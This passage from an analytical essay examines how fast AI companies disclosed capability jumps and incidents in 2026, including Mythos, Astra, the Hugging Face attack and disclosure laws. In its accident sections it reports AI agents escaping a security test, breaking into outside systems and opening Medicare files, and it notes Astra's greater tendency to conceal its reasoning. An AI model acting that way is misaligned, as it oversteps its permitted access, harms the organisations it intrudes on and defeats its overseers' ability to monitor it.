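| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 26 March | 26 March (existence), 7 April (details) | Selected partners from April |
| GPT-6 Astra | Before 7 August 2026; exact date unknown | 7 August, from OpenAI | 7 August | Limited customers from 3 September |
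| OpenAI's mathematics model | Unknown | September 2026 at the latest | September (first result), 6 October (722 manuscripts) | Unreleased in early October |

Anthropic's Mythos is the best-documented case. According to its system card, a technical report on the model, signs of unusual ability during training worried the company enough to hold a 24-hour safety review before letting staff use the model widely. Anthropic had not held such a review for any earlier model. Staff began using an early version on 24 February.

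The public learned about Mythos 30 days later because of a mistake. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the software behind Anthropic's blog made uploaded files public unless someone changed a setting. Close to 3,000 unpublished files were open to anyone who searched for them, including a draft announcement of Mythos. Two outside security researchers found the draft. When the reporter asked Anthropic about it, the company confirmed that it was testing its most capable model yet and that a few customers already had access.

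Anthropic published the system card on 7 April, according to *Overview*, a set of notes on the card. That was 42 days after staff began using the model. Fortune (2026) reports that the public got Fable 5, a model of the same class, on 9 June.

These intervals are much shorter than the three to nine months that the AI Futures Project guessed usually pass between a capability's first appearance and its announcement. The comparison is not quite fair, because Mythos must have had some of its abilities in training before 24 February. Grimes's formula for estimating how long secrets last gives a company of 3,000 people less than a 1 percent chance of exposure within six months, but one badly configured website was enough to cause the leak.

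OpenAI disclosed Astra on purpose and, by one measure, quickly. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, says OpenAI had concluded only the night before that Astra might be "Critical", the top level in the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework. A model qualifies if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

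One night is a very short delay, but it is measured from when OpenAI reached its conclusion, not from when the model was first used. OpenAI also announced a pause in internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, so staff were already using the model by then. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited "rapid progress in our internal research" as a further reason for stronger safeguards. Readers could tell from that phrase that OpenAI was making progress internally, but not how much.

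OpenAI was much less open about Astra's design. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that a new technique made Astra more powerful but left less of its reasoning visible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report confused. Two days later, at the launch, OpenAI said that Astra was more likely than earlier models to conceal its reasoning (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*). The public therefore knew about the model, its most dangerous ability and its greater tendency to conceal its reasoning, but not its design. Similarly, reporters knew the F-117 existed years before they knew its shape.

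OpenAI published results from its mathematics model without releasing the model. In September 2026 it claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it released 722 manuscripts written by the same model. Mathematicians outside OpenAI could judge from these what the model could do in their field, but they could not test it on anything else.

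None of these three advances stayed hidden for long after its first known date. But two of the three starting dates are missing, and a list of known models cannot include one that a company is still hiding. The cases are therefore better evidence that companies struggle to keep quiet about a model they plan to sell than that they would be unable to hide one they wanted to keep for themselves.

### Hiding an event and not knowing about it

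Companies took longer to report accidents. The delay includes the time a company takes to notice an accident, so only the time between noticing it and disclosing it can be concealment.

The attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, shows that an AI company can take days to notice what its own systems have done. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a security test and broke into the site. OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Until then, OpenAI could not have told anyone that its agents were involved.

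Other delays were longer and are harder to interpret:

- On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened Medicare files. Australia's government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later.
- On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into other organizations' systems in incidents going back to April, three to four months earlier.
- In September Google confirmed an incident from May, but only after a press report.

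Judging these cases requires knowing when each company found out. If OpenAI discovered the Medicare access in early September, it was slow to notice the problem but disclosed it quickly. If it found out in June, it kept quiet for nearly three months. Google looks more likely to have kept quiet, since it spoke only after a reporter had published, but it may have learned of the problem from the reporter's questions.

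Keeping quiet about an accident, even deliberately, is different from hiding a capability jump, because a company can disclose its models' capabilities without reporting their accidents. In April Anthropic told the public what Mythos could do to a computer system. It did not disclose until July that its models had been breaking into real systems, and it may not have known in April.

The accidents suggest that a company could fail to notice its own advance, whereas the argument about secret jumps usually assumes that somebody inside knows about them. Anthropic admitted in the Mythos system card that late in its testing it had found oversights that could have led it to underestimate what its models could do. An unnoticed jump would give outsiders as little time to respond as a hidden one, and employees couldn't leak it because they wouldn't know about it.

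### Who decided, and what the law required

Executives and senior staff made nearly all of these decisions. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final judgment on how a new model affects the company's assessment of catastrophic risk. Outside groups, including government bodies, tested Mythos, but Anthropic chose whom to invite. Anthropic also chose to withhold the model, and stressed that its safety policy had not required it to do so.

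The policy left a gap for models used only inside the company. Anthropic has to publish regular Risk Reports, but they need to cover an unreleased model only if the company itself decides that the model poses significant extra risk. Anthropic published its first report in February 2026, apparently on the same day staff began using Mythos, and the most capable model the report covered was the older Claude Opus 4.6. Leaving Mythos out may have been reasonable, since Anthropic had hardly begun to test it, but anyone who read the report that day would have had an outdated picture of the company's best model.

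OpenAI applied its own framework to Astra in much the same way. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). At the time, the administration was still working out how to evaluate models before release, and companies did not yet know how long a review would take or who would do it. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). It had restarted its largest training run four days earlier, after deciding for itself that the new safeguards were good enough.

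There is little public record of what the boards did in these events. Safety staff were more visible, partly because OpenAI dismissed three of them. After The Information's story about Astra's design, OpenAI began a leak inquiry and asked Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang to unlock their personal phones. Investigators suspected them of passing secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom METR had hired to help investigate the Hugging Face attack. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October. It also reports that OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak, an accusation he disputed.

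OpenAI told the press that the researchers had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three deny sharing any secrets, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the story. Balesni says the company had authorized him to talk to Greenblatt. OpenAI has not made public what information it thinks they mishandled, so outsiders cannot judge who is right. The effect on secrecy is the same either way. Korbak says his former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside evaluators.

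Outside evaluators may partly make up for this. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organizations whose staff will examine the company's models and safeguards from inside: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The arrangement includes rules for talking to employees, settling disputes and publishing results. The evaluators will understand the models much better than Rayburn understood the bomb. But like him, they get their information on terms set by the people they are checking, and METR said that in an earlier pilot OpenAI had removed some of the findings METR could share.

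The law required little disclosure. The main American statute, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model to others, but not when they only use it internally. They must also send a state office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and the state can keep these from the public. They must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and certain kinds of deception by a model, so a break-in with no injuries might not qualify.

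The California law does not directly require a company to report that its research has suddenly sped up. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models on the EU market to report serious incidents without undue delay, but the Act is harder to apply to a model that no customer can use. New York's law does not take effect until January 2027.

The federal government relied on promises. In late September 2026 the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump, agreeing to work with "independent auditors", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Clayton's force is also reviewing how companies report hacks and other incidents, and should finish around the start of February 2027. Engadget expects the Democratic majorities elected to Congress in November to investigate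 the companies. Albert Engel had to wait until May 1945 to see Oak Ridge, but AI companies would find it harder to delay a committee chairman with subpoena power.

### A model that doubles research speed for six months

Suppose a company with 3,000 employees gives its researchers a new model on 1 January, and the model doubles the speed of their progress until the end of June. Anthropic's policy sets its warning threshold at the same rate, with AI compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic judged that Mythos had not crossed this threshold, but it was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model.

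The extra lead over an equally good rival that keeps working at normal speed is:

extra lead = (*s* − 1) × *t*

Here *s* is the company's speed as a multiple of normal, and *t* is the number of months before the rival matches that speed. After six months at double speed, the company has made twelve months of progress and its lead has grown by six months. If the rival finds out after three months and immediately matches that speed, the lead grows by only three months.

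Different audiences would probably learn different things:

| Audience | What it would probably know | When |
|---|---|---|
| The company's leaders | That research feels faster; later, that the speed has doubled | January; March or April |
| A foreign intelligence service | Possibly everything, possibly nothing | Any time from January |
| The press and public | That a strong new model exists | February or March |
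| Rivals | That the model exists, and rumors that it speeds up research | February to April |
| Federal officials | The model's dangerous abilities, if the company invites them to test it | February to April |
| California's state office | A summary of the company's risk assessment, perhaps without the speed-up | By April |
| Legislators and the public | That research speed had doubled | July or later |

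These dates are rough judgments based on a handful of cases, chiefly Mythos. The leaders come first, but even they would need time to recognize a speed-up. Anthropic describes its evidence for one as performance trends, which are noisy and backward-looking, and staff reports, which are subjective. A doubling of speed would be hard to distinguish from one good month until several months had passed.

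The largest gap is between learning that the model exists and learning what it is doing. The press might report a powerful new model in February, and the company might confirm it, without anyone outside realizing that the next model would arrive in half the usual time. Outsiders might work this out in the summer, when the company released something surprisingly good. Members of Congress had similarly partial knowledge of Oak Ridge.

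A company determined to hide the model could do so better than this by limiting access to a hundred researchers and giving no outside testers or customers early access. It might then keep even the model's existence secret until June. But the model would speed up fewer researchers' work, the company would earn nothing from its best product, and nobody outside would check whether the model was safe. The company would also need those hundred researchers to agree with the decision, or at least not to object strongly.

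If AI progress ran at twice its normal speed, six months of secrecy would hide six months of extra progress. At ten times normal speed, it would hide 54 months. At that rate, a delay of 42 days, the time between the first wide use of Mythos inside Anthropic and the release of its system card, would hide about a year of extra progress.
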